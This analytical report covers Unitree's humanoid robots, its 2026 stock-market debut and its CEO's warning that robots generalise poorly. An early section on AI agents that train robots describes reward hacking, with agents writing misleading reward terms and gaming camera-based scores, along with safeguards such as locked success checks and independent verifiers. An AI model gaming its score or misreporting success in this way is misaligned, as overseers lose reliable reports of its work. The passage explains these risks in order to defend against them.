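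Wang's design has an advantage over DrEureka because it sends real results back to the agent. In *RoboBuilder*, agents can also propose changes to the simulator after a real test, and the system accepts only changes that pass an automatic check. These changes could make the next round of practice more useful, at least for drawers like those already tested.

### High scores without an open drawer

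An agent that optimises a score will find whatever raises it, including things nobody wanted. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives examples of misleading terms that language models put into rewards. When the task is to lift a pot, a model might reward the speed at which it rises. In another task, a model rewarded the robot for having the scissors open.

The drawer's speed is a bad thing to reward. If the score adds up that speed at every moment, a robot that opens the drawer 40 cm and stops earns 0.4 points. Reinforcement learning would favour rattling the drawer back and forth at 20 cm a second for ten seconds, which earns 2 points.

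Scoring only the final position removes that problem, but the check can still be wrong. For example, a shadow might look like an open drawer on camera. Xiao and colleagues used two camera views to check whether a zip tie was fastened, because in a single view a loose strap could appear to pass through the head. For the pins, the score combined the camera recording with the gripper's height and an estimate of the force on the gripper.

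The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own score. In *ENPIRE*, it can't alter the success check once policy improvement begins. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), which works in simulation, makes the execution records read-only and limits the number of runs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate checker compare the evidence with the goal instead of relying on the model's report that the task is done.

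All this makes the October version of Wang's loop, in which the model scores its own work, look riskier than the August version. Self-scoring is workable for checking whether a drawer is open, because a camera can show that. Tidying a room, the job Wang wants to offer first, is much harder to score. A robot could get a good score from a camera by pushing everything under the sofa. A person would notice, so a quick human check is probably the loop's best protection for now.

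### Robots are slow, and they break

Eureka's simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. If a real robot needs 30 seconds to open a drawer, close it and reset, it can make 120 attempts an hour. At that rate, the robot would need almost 17 hours to make the 2,000 attempts that the simulator could run in a minute.

In practice it would take longer. Xiao and colleagues found that robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. With eight robots, each robot worked for a smaller share of the time because the agents spent more time summarising one another's work. The number of tokens needed for a successful policy also grew much faster than the time saved.

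Wang's stated aim is a loop that could speed up the development of robot algorithms exponentially, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Physical trials make that difficult. Suppose a team spends 80% of its time on programming and analysis and 20% on robot trials, and AI makes the first part k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

For k = 10 the speed-up is about 3.6, and even with instant programming it can't exceed 5. More robots would also shorten the trials, but at the rising cost just described. A fivefold speed-up would still be extremely valuable, though it isn't exponential.

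Hardware also breaks, and a humanoid is more likely to be damaged than an arm bolted to a table. Unitree's H2-X lost its balance while landing a side somersault and snapped a lower leg, as 孟 (2026) reports in *宇树用利润换时间，具身智能离物理AI临界点还有多远？*. Opening drawers is gentler work, but an agent testing hundreds of programs will sometimes make the robot pull too hard and fall backwards. Xiao and colleagues confined their robot arms to a safe region and ended any attempt that left it. Such a region would be harder to define for a robot that has to walk across a kitchen.

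### Faster learning is not the same as generalisation

The loop directly addresses Wang's complaint that every new task needs fresh training. If agents can develop a new skill in an afternoon with little help, retraining becomes much cheaper and might be practical even for a factory that changes its product twice a year.

The loop should also help with the last few millimetres, since inserting a pin into a 4 mm hole is the kind of contact problem Wang described. But the agents solved it by practising that specific task on those benches. *HARBOR* (2026), which automates reinforcement learning from building the simulation to training the policy, is also designed for individual tasks, with more general policies as a later goal.

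There are some signs that what agents learn on one task can help with another. After the pin task, the agents in *ENPIRE* wrote down what they had learned about training, and agents that received these notes reached a high success rate at seating graphics cards in their sockets. The notes passed on knowledge of how to train a robot, but the robot itself still had to practise with the cards.

Whether the loop improves generalisation depends largely on what it scores. If every score comes from one drawer, the agent will produce a program that suits that drawer. Unitree could let the agent practise on 30 drawers and accept a change only if it also improved results on ten others. It would have to replace those ten from time to time, because an agent that keeps revising its code to raise the score will gradually fit the code to them as well. *Embodied Turing Machines* uses a related safeguard,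 merging a change only if results on other tasks don't get worse. This should stop a change that helps with drawers from making the robot worse at opening cupboards.

Wang's third reason, the experience of deployed robots, is the most plausible way for the loop to improve how robots perform in unfamiliar homes. Thousands of robots in thousands of kitchens would supply the variety that a laboratory lacks. But few people will buy a household robot that can't yet cope with their kitchen, so the loop depends on the deployment it is supposed to make possible. Unitree has built more than 10,000 G1s, according to Xinhua, but its main customers are in research and education, where robots rarely encounter household problems such as sticky drawers.

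The loop only partly addresses the bottleneck Wang named. It could make robots more precise at practised jobs and lower the cost of teaching them each new job, and there is already good evidence for both. To meet the 80% test, Unitree would have to show that a robot can open drawers in homes not used in the scoring, and report how many hours its engineers spent helping.

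## Who buys humanoids, and how well do they work?

Most buyers of Unitree's humanoids want a robot to experiment on, teach with or put on a stage, not one to do housework or factory work. Much of the evidence comes from the May 2026 draft of Unitree's prospectus, which described the company's business to investors before it sold shares.

### What Unitree's customers pay for

Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for 868 million yuan (roughly $125 million). Humanoids overtook robot dogs that year and brought in about half of the company's revenue.

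| Year | Built | Shipped | Sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 593,400 yuan |
| 2024 | 545 | 537 | 412 | 260,400 yuan |
| 2025 | 5,716 | 5,511 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan |

Fewer robots count as sold than as shipped because Unitree records a sale only after the customer has accepted the robot.

Unitree lists the main uses of its robots as research, application development, teaching, cultural performances and "intelligent services". *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026) reports that research accounts for most of the company's sales. Unitree tells investors that, outside particular settings, consumers have no pressing need for a general-purpose robot. It also says that people, conventional robots and other automated equipment are still better value in many industrial settings.

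The basic versions of the G1, R1 and H2 walk, run, dance and interact in response to standard commands, and their owners can't program them to do anything else. Each robot also has a developer version, labelled EDU, that lets the buyer add AI models, software and hardware. By May 2026 a basic G1 cost 85,000 yuan and the cheapest R1 cost 29,900. The average humanoid sold in 2025 cost almost twice as much as the basic G1, so much of the revenue must have come from developer versions and larger robots.

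A university that buys one of these robots gets motors, sensors, balance software and a way to control them. The buyer has to make the robot useful, and often buys it for that purpose. Wang told investors before the listing that developers could customise the hardware, add accessories and upgrade modules, according to China Securities Journal (2026). These sales are good business for Unitree, which had a gross margin of 60% across its products in 2025, but they are not evidence that the robots can do a job.

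Unitree doesn't depend on any one large customer. Its five biggest customers provided 12% of revenue in 2025, and the biggest, an unnamed European buyer, provided about 3%. Industrial groups such as State Grid, PetroChina, Amazon and BASF have tried out its robots, but these include robot dogs as well as humanoids, and the dogs do most of the established inspection work.

Gordon reports that the United States provided 18% of Unitree's revenue in 2025. In late July 2026, the US government barred new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs on national security grounds, but exempted models already sold there. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, warned that Unitree might lose useful feedback from American customers as well as revenue. Losing that feedback would hurt Unitree because its customers do so much of the development.

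Unitree's own factory would be the easiest place to use its humanoids, but the company still relies on outsourced workers there, which suggests that the robots cannot yet do the work cheaply. Unitree spent 68 million yuan on outsourced labour in 2025, up from 19 million the year before. These workers mainly do repetitive, fairly simple assembly and testing, the kind of work people expect humanoids to take over. Early in 2026, Unitree completed a pilot in the factory in which an AI model called UnifoLM-X1-0 assembled joint motors without human control. Yet in its prospectus, the company names automated production lines, not humanoids, as the way to reduce its need for outside workers.

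### Did the world ship 40,000 humanoids or 19,000?

*China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026) cites an industry report that put China's humanoid shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. The report was released at the World Robot Conference on the day of Wang's keynote. Its figures imply a world total of at least 41,000, but the investment bank Morgan Stanley put the total for the same six months at about 19,000.

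The counts most likely differ because they define humanoids differently. Unitree's figure of 5,511 for 2025 leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base, while other counts include them. Companies also treat size differently. The Shenzhen company UBTECH reports 1,079 sales in 2025 but counts only full-size humanoids, while its rival Leju gives separate totals for full-size and smaller models. Counting shipments instead of completed sales makes much less difference, only about 6% for Unitree in 2025.

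Unitree's revenue provides a rough check on the larger number. In May the company expected revenue of 1.05 to 1.13 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If humanoids still made up half of that, and their average price had fallen by half since 2025, Unitree would have sold roughly 6,500 to 7,000. Other makers would have had to ship about 34,000 to reach the conference report's total. According to Unitree, only a few companies shipped more than 1,000 humanoids in all of 2025. A broad definition is a more plausible explanation for the total than growth on that scale, though some newcomers have grown fast.

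Exports were too few to close the gap. China exported more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the same six months, according to customs data in Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That category's name could easily cover robot dogs too, but even if all of the exports were humanoids, most of the 40,000 would have stayed in China.

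Morgan Stanley also estimates that about 65% of the robots, a little over 12,000, went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. That leaves fewer than 7,000 for every other purpose, including factories and warehouses.

Some demand for robots comes from data collection, which is meant to make later robots useful. Training grounds need robots for this even if no one would yet use them for paid work. By June 2026 China had more than 70 training grounds for embodied AI and another 46 under construction or planned, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026).

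### Could the surge be "illusionary"?

Gordon quotes analysts at the bank HSBC as saying in mid-July that the rise in shipments "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to last another one to two years unless robot makers' AI improved significantly. Huanqiu's *宇树科技冲A前夕* (2026) similarly reports that analysts describe most current orders as trial purchases.

Laboratories and stage-show operators may not place many repeat orders. A laboratory that has bought two G1s has little reason to buy 50 more the next year, while a warehouse that saves money with its first robot has reason to buy more. Stage shows depend on novelty, and Unitree warns that weaker demand for rented robots could set off price competition among manufacturers.

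Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, defends the entertainment market in Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026). He argues that people's enjoyment of singing and dancing robots is a legitimate commercial demand, and that robots built for the stage gather data for better products. He is right that a paid performance is a real sale, so "illusionary" is too strong a word for the robots already shipped. HSBC's doubt about the next two years is still reasonable. There would be less reason for it if a large share of buyers were buying again because their robots had paid for themselves.

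### Humanoids that already have jobs

Some robots at the conference did have customers of that kind in mind. Xu Xiaolan, who chairs the Chinese Institute of Electronics, said that nearly ten major carmakers, including BYD and SAIC, were testing embodied AI on production lines for jobs such as moving materials and loading parts. Logistics and services seem to be further along:

| Company | Job | Where | What is known about performance |
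|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxea | Fetching and packing orders | Warehouses in Beijing and other cities | Just over a minute to deliver a bottle of water at the conference |
| UBTECH | Sorting goods | Customer sites in South Korea and Australia | In regular use, without published speeds or success rates |
| Galbot | Picking medicines, moving and stacking loads | Pharmacies, the battery maker CATL, Bosch and carmakers | Loads of up to 50 kg |
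| AiMOGA | Directing traffic and warning riders without helmets | 31 Chinese cities | Works in coordination with traffic lights |
| Ai² Robotics | Serving drinks | APEC media centre in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Seven robots worked on seven consecutive days |

Xinhua is the source for Galaxea, Liao for Galbot, and Global Times for UBTECH and AiMOGA. Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) describes the drinks service.

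A buyer would want to know how long each of these robots takes to do a job, how often it succeeds, how often a person has to step in, and how much work it does in a shift compared with a person. Galaxea's one-minute figure covers only time, and only for one light item. A week of serving drinks is good evidence of endurance, but it would be more useful with a count of the drinks served and the times staff had to help.

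Despite their numbers, the traffic robots are less relevant to Wang's complaint than UBTECH's sorting system, because they watch, signal and speak but handle almost no objects. Jiao Jichao, a vice president of UBTECH, said that Huawei and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had also begun buying the company's robots for their production lines in 2026. He didn't say how many, and a first purchase by a large manufacturer is often a trial.

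American companies have deployed far fewer. Figure tested its Figure 02 in a car factory, and Agility Robotics has aimed its humanoid at commercial work for several years. But each shipped only about 150 robots in 2025, according to an estimate in Unitree's prospectus that neither company has confirmed. Tesla was still using its robots only internally.

Many warehouse jobs don't require legs. Unitree acknowledges that a humanoid upper body on wheels moves more efficiently on flat floors, runs for longer, is more stable and costs less than one on legs. It expects this design to be practical early on in logistics, guiding visitors and reception work. The company sells a wheeled model, the G1-D, which it recommends for workshops partly because it is hard to knock over. The shipment figure that ranks Unitree first in the world excludes wheeled robots, although the company considers them best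 suited to some of the first real jobs.

### What three-quarters of human speed means

At the conference, Gao Jiyang of Galaxea put robots' efficiency at 70 to 80% of a human's. At 75%, a robot takes 80 seconds to do a job that takes a person 60. But it can work longer hours, and in a 20-hour day it would do as much as a person could in 15 hours, or nearly two eight-hour shifts.

The extra hours help only if the work can wait. Parcels that arrive in the evening can wait until morning, but each station on a car assembly line must finish its part of the job within a set interval, called the takt time. If the takt time is 60 seconds, a robot that needs 80 delays the rest of the line, however many hours it works.

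Failures matter at least as much as speed. Suppose a robot does 45 jobs an hour and a person needs three minutes to put each failure right. The number of robots one person can look after is then

robots per person = 60 / (45 × failure rate × 3)

At a 2% failure rate, one person could in principle look after about 22 robots. At 20%, one person could look after only about two, and the warehouse would need people to deal with robot failures instead of packing boxes.

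Gao also estimates that a long task takes ten hours of extra training. That matters little for a job that stays the same all year, but if a factory changed the task every day, a robot on a 20-hour schedule would spend half its time learning. Gao hopes the training will take only one hour in 2027, which would make that factory a possible customer.

吴 and colleagues report that Gao also expects companies to change how they sell robots. He said that before 2026, the AI model's ability was almost never the main selling point. Companies sold whole machines at gross margins of 40 to 60%. Next, he expects customers to subscribe to a solution for one specific job, and the seller's margin on the machine to fall to about 20%. Eventually, customers would pay for the robot's AI by usage, and companies might sell the machine at a loss.

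Unitree's 60% margin fits the first stage well. Moving to the second stage would shift much of the risk from the buyer to the supplier. When a university buys a G1, Unitree is paid even if the university's experiment fails, but a supplier that charges for packed orders earns nothing when its robot drops them.

### When would a night-shift robot pay for itself?

Galaxea's chief financial officer, Luo Tianqi, makes a good case for starting with warehouses at night. Few orders come in, but someone still has to be there to pack them, so the warehouse pays for a whole shift to get a small amount of work. He told Xinhua that replacing these workers with robots was "economically viable". He didn't give the calculation, but an example with assumed figures shows what it depends on:

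- The robot costs 300,000 yuan, including installation and training.
- It replaces night staff who cost 120,000 yuan a year.
- Maintenance, electricity and software cost 40,000 yuan a year.
- The warehouse receives 100 orders a night, or 36,500 a year.
- A remote worker can put any failure right, at a cost of 10 yuan each time.

The payback period is then

years to pay back = 300,000 / (120,000 − 40,000 − 10 × failures per year)

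| Success rate | Failures per year | Yearly saving | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,300 | 7,000 yuan | 43 years |
| 95% | 1,825 | 61,750 yuan | 4.9 years |
| 98% | 730 | 72,700 yuan | 4.1 years |
| 99.9% | about 37 | about 79,600 yuan | 3.8 years |

At an 80% success rate, the robot would wear out long before it paid for itself. Whether the project makes sense depends on raising that rate to 95%, while going from 98 to 99.9% would shorten the payback period by only a few months. Speed hardly matters here, because 100 orders at just over a minute each take less than two hours of the night.

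The assumption about remote help is the weakest. If one failure in ten required someone to drive to the warehouse, at 200 yuan a visit, the payback period at a 98% success rate would rise from 4.1 to 5.2 years. If the warehouse had to keep a person on site in case the robot failed, it would save no money.

Four years is also a long time to wait for a robot to pay for itself when better ones come out every year. A warehouse could cut the wait to about two years if the robot replaced a second shift of the same size, assuming its running costs also doubled. At 166,400 yuan, the average price of a Unitree humanoid in 2025, a robot working only the night shift would pay for itself in 2.3 years, but that price doesn't include software that can pack orders.

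### The case for narrow robots

If numbers like these are realistic, some robots can be products without any breakthrough. A pharmacy needs a robot that picks the right box from fixed shelves, not one that can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom, and it can pay for retraining when the stock changes. Wang's claim that success approaches 100% in a fixed setting supports this.

Customers have also begun to judge robots this way. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Beijing company ROBOTERA, told Global Times that more of them now work out their return on investment. ROBOTERA went into logistics early, partly because people in sorting centres often work after midnight and without air conditioning. Logistics customers also set clear requirements for takt time and accuracy, so a supplier knows what its robot has to achieve.

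But robots built for narrow jobs also compete with conveyors and purpose-built machines, which are usually faster if the job never changes. A vending machine can deliver a bottle of water in a few seconds without a camera or an AI model. A humanoid makes sense for work that is too varied for such a machine but regular enough to retrain the robot for. Examples could include picking thousands of differently shaped medicine packets at night, or loading mixed parts in a factory that can't afford to rebuild its line.

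Unitree is not well placed to find all these jobs. It had 516 employees at the end of 2025, and it tells investors that its limited team and focus on general-purpose robots make it hard to develop products for many particular uses, so it may miss some of those markets. Wang's decision to wait for better generalisation is therefore partly a business choice. Unitree can sell the same body to thousands of developers, whereas a company like Galaxea has to make one job work for each customer.

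Wang explained his reluctance at a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin in June 2025, saying that a company that enters a market before its technology is ready will struggle and may suffer heavy losses (Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025)). That is good advice for a company considering a household robot, but a less convincing reason to stay out of a warehouse where a rival's robots already pack orders every night.

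### What better AI wouldn't supply

A robot that passed the 80% test would still need several things that don't come from a better model. In Tianjin, Wang called safety the most serious problem for household robots and said it might matter more than technical ability when robots are close to people. He said that at one event, a customer's robot built on a Unitree platform stepped on a little girl's shoe. The robot missed her foot and didn't fall on her, but he still considered the incident a major warning.

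A fall would be much worse. The H2 weighs about 70 kg. If its centre of mass dropped 80 cm, it would release about 550 joules, as much as a 25 kg bag of cement falling from more than two metres. A better control policy would make falls rarer, but a broken joint or a flat battery could still cause one. An emergency stop wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a robot on two legs has to keep balancing to stay upright, while an industrial arm can lock its joints and stay where it is. Homes will probably need robots that are lighter, softer or on wheels.

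Hands are another weak point. Unitree names the precision and durability of robot hands among the reasons why large-scale use may come late. Its own range illustrates the compromise between strength and dexterity:

| Hand | Design | Touch sensors | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dex1-1 | Simple gripper | none listed | 20 kg |
| Dex3-1 | Three fingers | 33 | about 0.5 kg |
| Dex5-1 | Five fingers | 94 | 4.5 kg |

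The three-fingered hand can hold no more than a full half-litre bottle of water. The five-fingered hand is much stronger, but it has 20 separately controlled movements to maintain and adds a kilogram to the arm's load. For a warehouse that handles only boxes, the plain gripper may well be the best choice.

Battery life is another problem. Unitree gives running times for its robot dogs, typically two to five hours without a load, but none in its specifications for the humanoids. It warns that nobody has tested their endurance on a large scale. In a warehouse, replaceable batteries solve most of the problem, and Galbot says its S1 can change its own battery. If a battery lasted two hours and took five minutes to change, the robot would lose only 4% of its working time. But a robot on duty for 20 hours a day would use about 3,650 charges a year. If each battery survived 1,000 charges, the owner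 would have to buy three or four new ones every year.

Repairs would add to the bill. A humanoid typically contains more than a thousand precision parts, according to Unitree's prospectus. If it had exactly 1,000, and each had a 99.99% chance of lasting a year, about one robot in ten would still break down within that year:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If each part had a 99.9% chance instead, 63% of the robots would break down. Real parts don't fail independently, and some failures would be trivial, but parts that each seem very reliable can still make an unreliable robot.

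The same arithmetic applies in the factory. If one part in 10,000 is faulty, about one new robot in ten contains a fault that somebody has to find and fix before delivery. This helps explain why, in February, Wang included low production yields among the obstacles to mass adoption. Unitree relies mainly on outsourced workers for assembly, and it warns that differences in their skills and standards could cause more quality problems as production grows.

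Current customers can tolerate much of this. A robotics laboratory has engineers who can replace a knee motor, and it may lose a week of experiments if a robot breaks. A family relying on a humanoid to help an elderly parent would need a technician the same day, so a company selling to households would have to build a repair network as well as a better robot.

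## Why did the caution come the day after a 460% rise?

The caution and the rise had mostly separate causes. Wang spoke on 20 August because the World Robot Conference, where he had also spoken in 2025, took place that week. Unitree had already published most of his warnings in its draft prospectus in March. The shares rose so much largely because a great many investors wanted the few that were for sale.

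### The offer, the opening and the close

Unitree sold 40.45 million new shares at 150.80 yuan each on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. After the sale, the new shares made up 10% of the company's total of about 404.5 million. Trading began on 19 August.

| | Price per share | Value of the whole company | Multiple of 2025 net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
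| Offer | 150.80 yuan | 61 billion yuan | 219 |
| Opening | 1,100 yuan | 445 billion yuan | about 1,600 |
| Close | 845 yuan | 342 billion yuan | about 1,230 |

Gordon put Unitree's value after the first day at $66 billion, a figure that other reports repeated. TechNode's *Unitree debuts in Shanghai at a market value of about RMB445 billion* (2026) shows that this figure was based on the opening price. At the close, the company was worth about $50 billion, according to *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026). That was still more than the $39 billion valuation investors gave Figure in September 2025.

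An accounting charge makes Unitree's price-to-earnings multiples look higher than they should. The company's net profit for 2025 was 278 million yuan, but the prospectus also gives 591 million excluding one-off items, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. The main one-off item was a non-cash charge of 349 million yuan for employee shares, partly offset by other items. On the larger profit, the offer price was about 103 times earnings and the first close about 580 times. The average for Chinese makers of general equipment was 38.56, so the shares were very expensive on either profit figure.

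### How a new share rises 460% in a day

Gordon reports that mainland regulators try to keep offer prices low to protect small investors if the excitement fades. Unitree's offer price was low only compared with what buyers would pay. According to Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026), the company first aimed to raise 4.2 billion yuan, which works out at about 104 yuan a share, but it raised 6.1 billion.

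Small investors applied for more than 8,000 times the shares available to them, a STAR Market record, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026). Institutions bid for 71.46 billion shares, which is 177 times Unitree's total number of shares and would have cost 10.8 trillion yuan. Applicants ask for far more than they want because they expect to receive only a small fraction of what they request.

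The 8,000 figure is weak evidence of confidence in humanoids, because even somebody with no opinion about robots has a strong incentive to apply. A standard lot of 500 shares had gained about 347,000 yuan by the first close. With a one-in-8,000 chance of getting a lot, each application would be worth about 43 yuan on average, and applying costs almost nothing.

Once trading began, buyers were competing for very little stock. *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) reports that only 30.09 million shares, or 7.44% of the company, were tradable at first. Chinese rules bar pre-listing investors from selling for at least a year, and a controlling shareholder such as Wang for three. Early investors who thought 845 yuan was absurd couldn't sell at that price, so the most enthusiastic buyers had an outsized influence on it. At the close, the tradable shares were worth 25 billion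 yuan, and their price valued the whole company at 342 billion.

The STAR Market normally stops a share from moving more than 20% in a day, but it lifts the limit for a new stock's first five trading days. Under the normal limit, the climb from 150.80 to 845 yuan would have taken at least ten trading days, giving investors time to reconsider.

Investors who had received shares in the offer made the big gains on 19 August, while most people who bought that day didn't share in the 460% rise. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026) reports that 85.28% of the tradable shares changed hands that day, for 23.16 billion yuan. That implies an average price of about 903 yuan, so the average purchase was down about 6% by the close.

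Other technology companies have had similar first days in Shanghai. CXMT, a memory chip maker, also rose 460% on its debut on 27 July, according to Gordon. In December 2025 the AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX closed their first days up about 425% and almost 700% respectively. Caixin called Unitree's gain the largest of 2026 so far, but it published within an hour of the opening, when the shares were up 629%.

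CXMT sells a component that computer makers already need in huge quantities, while Unitree sells mostly to laboratories. If two such different businesses gain the same percentage, the way Shanghai sells new shares probably explains much of the gain. The fall in a rival's shares also supports this explanation. Hong Kong-listed UBTECH fell 10.6% during Unitree's first day, according to ABC News' *Shares in Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree soar in Shanghai trading debut* (2026). Good news about humanoids in general should have lifted both companies. Some investors may have held UBTECH as a substitute and switched when they could buy Unitree, although that is an inference.

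### What would make 845 yuan a fair price?

Investors also had real growth to consider, as Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, from 393 million to 1.7 billion yuan. The research firm IDC expects global humanoid shipments to exceed 510,000 in 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much growth the first close required. Suppose that Unitree eventually becomes an ordinary machinery company whose shares trade at 38.56 times earnings. To be worth 342 billion yuan at that point, it would need

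yearly profit = 342 billion / 38.56 ≈ 8.9 billion yuan

That is 15 times its 2025 profit excluding one-off items. If Unitree could still keep about 35% of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about 25 billion yuan. It had 32.4% of the humanoid market in 2025. The same share of IDC's forecast would be about 165,000 robots, which would bring in 16.5 billion yuan at 100,000 yuan each. Robot dogs and components would have to supply the rest. Even then, someone who bought at 845 yuan would only break even.

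Sales on that scale are hard to imagine if humanoids remain laboratory equipment instead of becoming useful in homes and ordinary factories. The share price therefore depended on the problem Wang described the next day.

Analysts, including some who recommended the shares, were less enthusiastic than the buyers. The Japanese bank Nomura gave Unitree a "buy" rating on its first day of trading, but its target price of 370 yuan was 56% below the first close, though more than twice the offer price. Nomura valued the company at 25 times its forecast sales for 2027, which implies a forecast of about 6 billion yuan, three and a half times sales in 2025.

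HSBC had already doubted that the boom in shipments would last. According to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026), Pan Helin, an economist who advises China's industry ministry, thought a true boom might come next year or in a decade. He said humanoids struggled to compete with industrial robots in factories and robot vacuums in homes.

Even a boom wouldn't necessarily favour Unitree. Ma cites industry data showing that its rival AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 5,900 for Unitree.

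### How much does the US import ban matter?

The US Federal Communications Commission announced its ban on new foreign-made robots in late July, before Unitree's shares went on sale. Unitree warned investors that the ban could reduce its American sales and that Washington might extend it.

ABC News puts the American share of Unitree's 2025 revenue at roughly 13% and attributes the figure to the company, so it is probably more reliable than the 18% Gordon reported. At 13%, American sales were about 220 million yuan. Unitree's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 270 million yuan higher than a year earlier, so at that rate of growth it could replace its American sales fairly quickly.

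The exemption for existing models will lose value over time. Unitree released four humanoid series in about 26 months, and an American laboratory choosing a robot in 2028 may not want one designed in 2025. But investors knew about the ban before they paid 845 yuan, so it can't explain why the shares fell the next day.

### Most of the warnings were five months old

In March, Unitree told prospective investors much of what Wang would say in August:

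| Subject | Draft prospectus, March 2026 | Keynote, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar settings | Models generalise to a limited degree, and robots don't yet adapt fully to non-standard settings | Success drops severely after a small change |
| Efficiency | Robots may not work efficiently enough for commercial needs unless the technology improves | Robots are less efficient than people at assembly |
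| Use at work | Unitree has tested its general model in places such as its own factory, but hasn't put it in products at scale | Unitree is holding back from a large rollout |
| Timing | Large-scale commercial use could face material delays | A breakthrough will take two to ten years |

According to the draft, the large AI models that would interpret scenes and plan tasks were still being researched and tested worldwide, and had to become more stable, more reliable and better at generalising. If Unitree and the rest of the industry failed to make significant progress, the timing of large-scale use would be uncertain.

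Lawyers and bankers write such passages partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and investors often skim them. But the ones in this prospectus were unusually specific, and they covered the same weakness as Wang's keynote, that humanoids don't generalise well. Buyers who had read the prospectus already knew this before his speech.

But the prospectus was also optimistic. In a letter to investors at the front, Wang wrote that humanity stood "on the eve of a global breakthrough in AI and embodied intelligence technology". In August he allowed for a wait of ten years. The prospectus contained both his optimism and his caution months before anyone could trade the shares.

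### Why did he say it on 20 August?

The dates have an ordinary explanation. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) notes that the yearly conference opened on 19 August, the day trading began. The listing date depended on a separate process. The exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June, a record pace. The company took subscriptions on 10 August. Unitree may have liked the idea of listing during the industry's biggest week, but there is no evidence that it arranged the dates. If it did, publicity is a more likely reason than a wish to sound cautious.

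The content is also unsurprising, because Wang had complained about the same weakness at the 2025 conference. But the slow case of five to ten years needs explaining, because he had given only the fast case of two to three years at the forum in Xi'an four weeks before the keynote. Unitree then priced and sold its shares, and he gave the whole range on the second day of trading.

The timing is the best evidence that Wang held back his slower forecast until Unitree had raised its money, but it isn't strong evidence. In February, while Unitree was preparing its application, he had said publicly that large-scale commercial use might take up to a decade. The prospectus also warned of delay, though without a date. His forum talk may have been too short to include the slower forecast, or reporters may have left it out.

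Legal caution is another possible motive, but it doesn't fit well with what Wang said after August. Once his company was listed, he had to be careful about what he promised, because investors who lost money could complain that he had misled them. That duty applied equally in the autumn, yet he shortened his forecast in October and told the APEC summit in November that the breakthrough might come fairly soon.

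He may also have wanted to lower expectations, though he hasn't said so. His stake of about a fifth of the company was worth more than $12 billion on paper, but he couldn't sell it for three years. He therefore had little to gain from a very high price in the first week, and he might suffer later if the company disappointed its new shareholders. But he didn't behave like someone trying to talk the shares down. In the same keynote, he said the industry would "certainly" solve the problem and promoted a self-evolution loop that could speed up the work.

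Unitree's plans for the money also make the caution seem less odd. The company assigned about 2 billion yuan, nearly half of the 4.2 billion it had planned to raise, to research on AI models for robots, and only about 0.6 billion to its new factory. Wang's speech described the problem that his new shareholders had just funded him to work on. If robots already worked well in unfamiliar places, Unitree would have had less reason to ask investors for the 2 billion.

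### Did the speech move the shares?

On the day of the keynote, the shares were down 11% when Baptista and colleagues reported on it and closed down 18.7% at 687 yuan, which cut the company's value by about 64 billion yuan. The fall deepened as news of the speech spread, as one would expect if the speech had worried investors.

However, the fall had begun before Wang spoke. The shares lost 23% between the opening and the close on Wednesday, and many of Wednesday's buyers began Thursday with a loss. Investors who had received shares in the offer still had a very large profit to protect. The analysts Global Times interviewed called Thursday's drop a normal adjustment after an "extremely hot" offering, and none blamed the keynote. Global Times is state-run and has some interest in calming investors, but the explanation is reasonable.

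The shares also kept falling without any new speech. They lost another 2% on Friday and 10.3% on Monday, closing at 603.08 yuan. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026) quotes Shen Meng, of the investment bank Chanson & Co, who pointed to a wave of large share offerings absorbing investors' money and to a move out of the sector. An unnamed investor told the outlet that embodied AI was in a bubble. Monday was also the first trading day after Unitree's robots failed to win a medal at the World Humanoid Robot Games, where a rival cleared 2.88 metres and easily beat the two-metre jump Unitree had announced the week before.

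Unitree's share price didn't move consistently with Wang's later remarks either. It closed at 761.01 yuan on 10 November and had fallen to about 590 by 20 November, three days after his more optimistic speech at APEC, during a general sell-off in Chinese shares. But the shares recovered strongly in October, the month he shortened his forecast.

The keynote may have contributed to Thursday's fall, but it was probably not the main cause. Minute-by-minute trading data would be a better test. A sudden drop during the speech, without a similar drop in other newly listed technology companies, would be good evidence that Wang's words had an effect.

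### Down to 404 yuan and back above 700

By early September the shares had lost half of their opening price, and they went on falling until the middle of October.

| Date | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August, close | 687 yuan | 278 billion yuan |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 yuan | 239 billion yuan |
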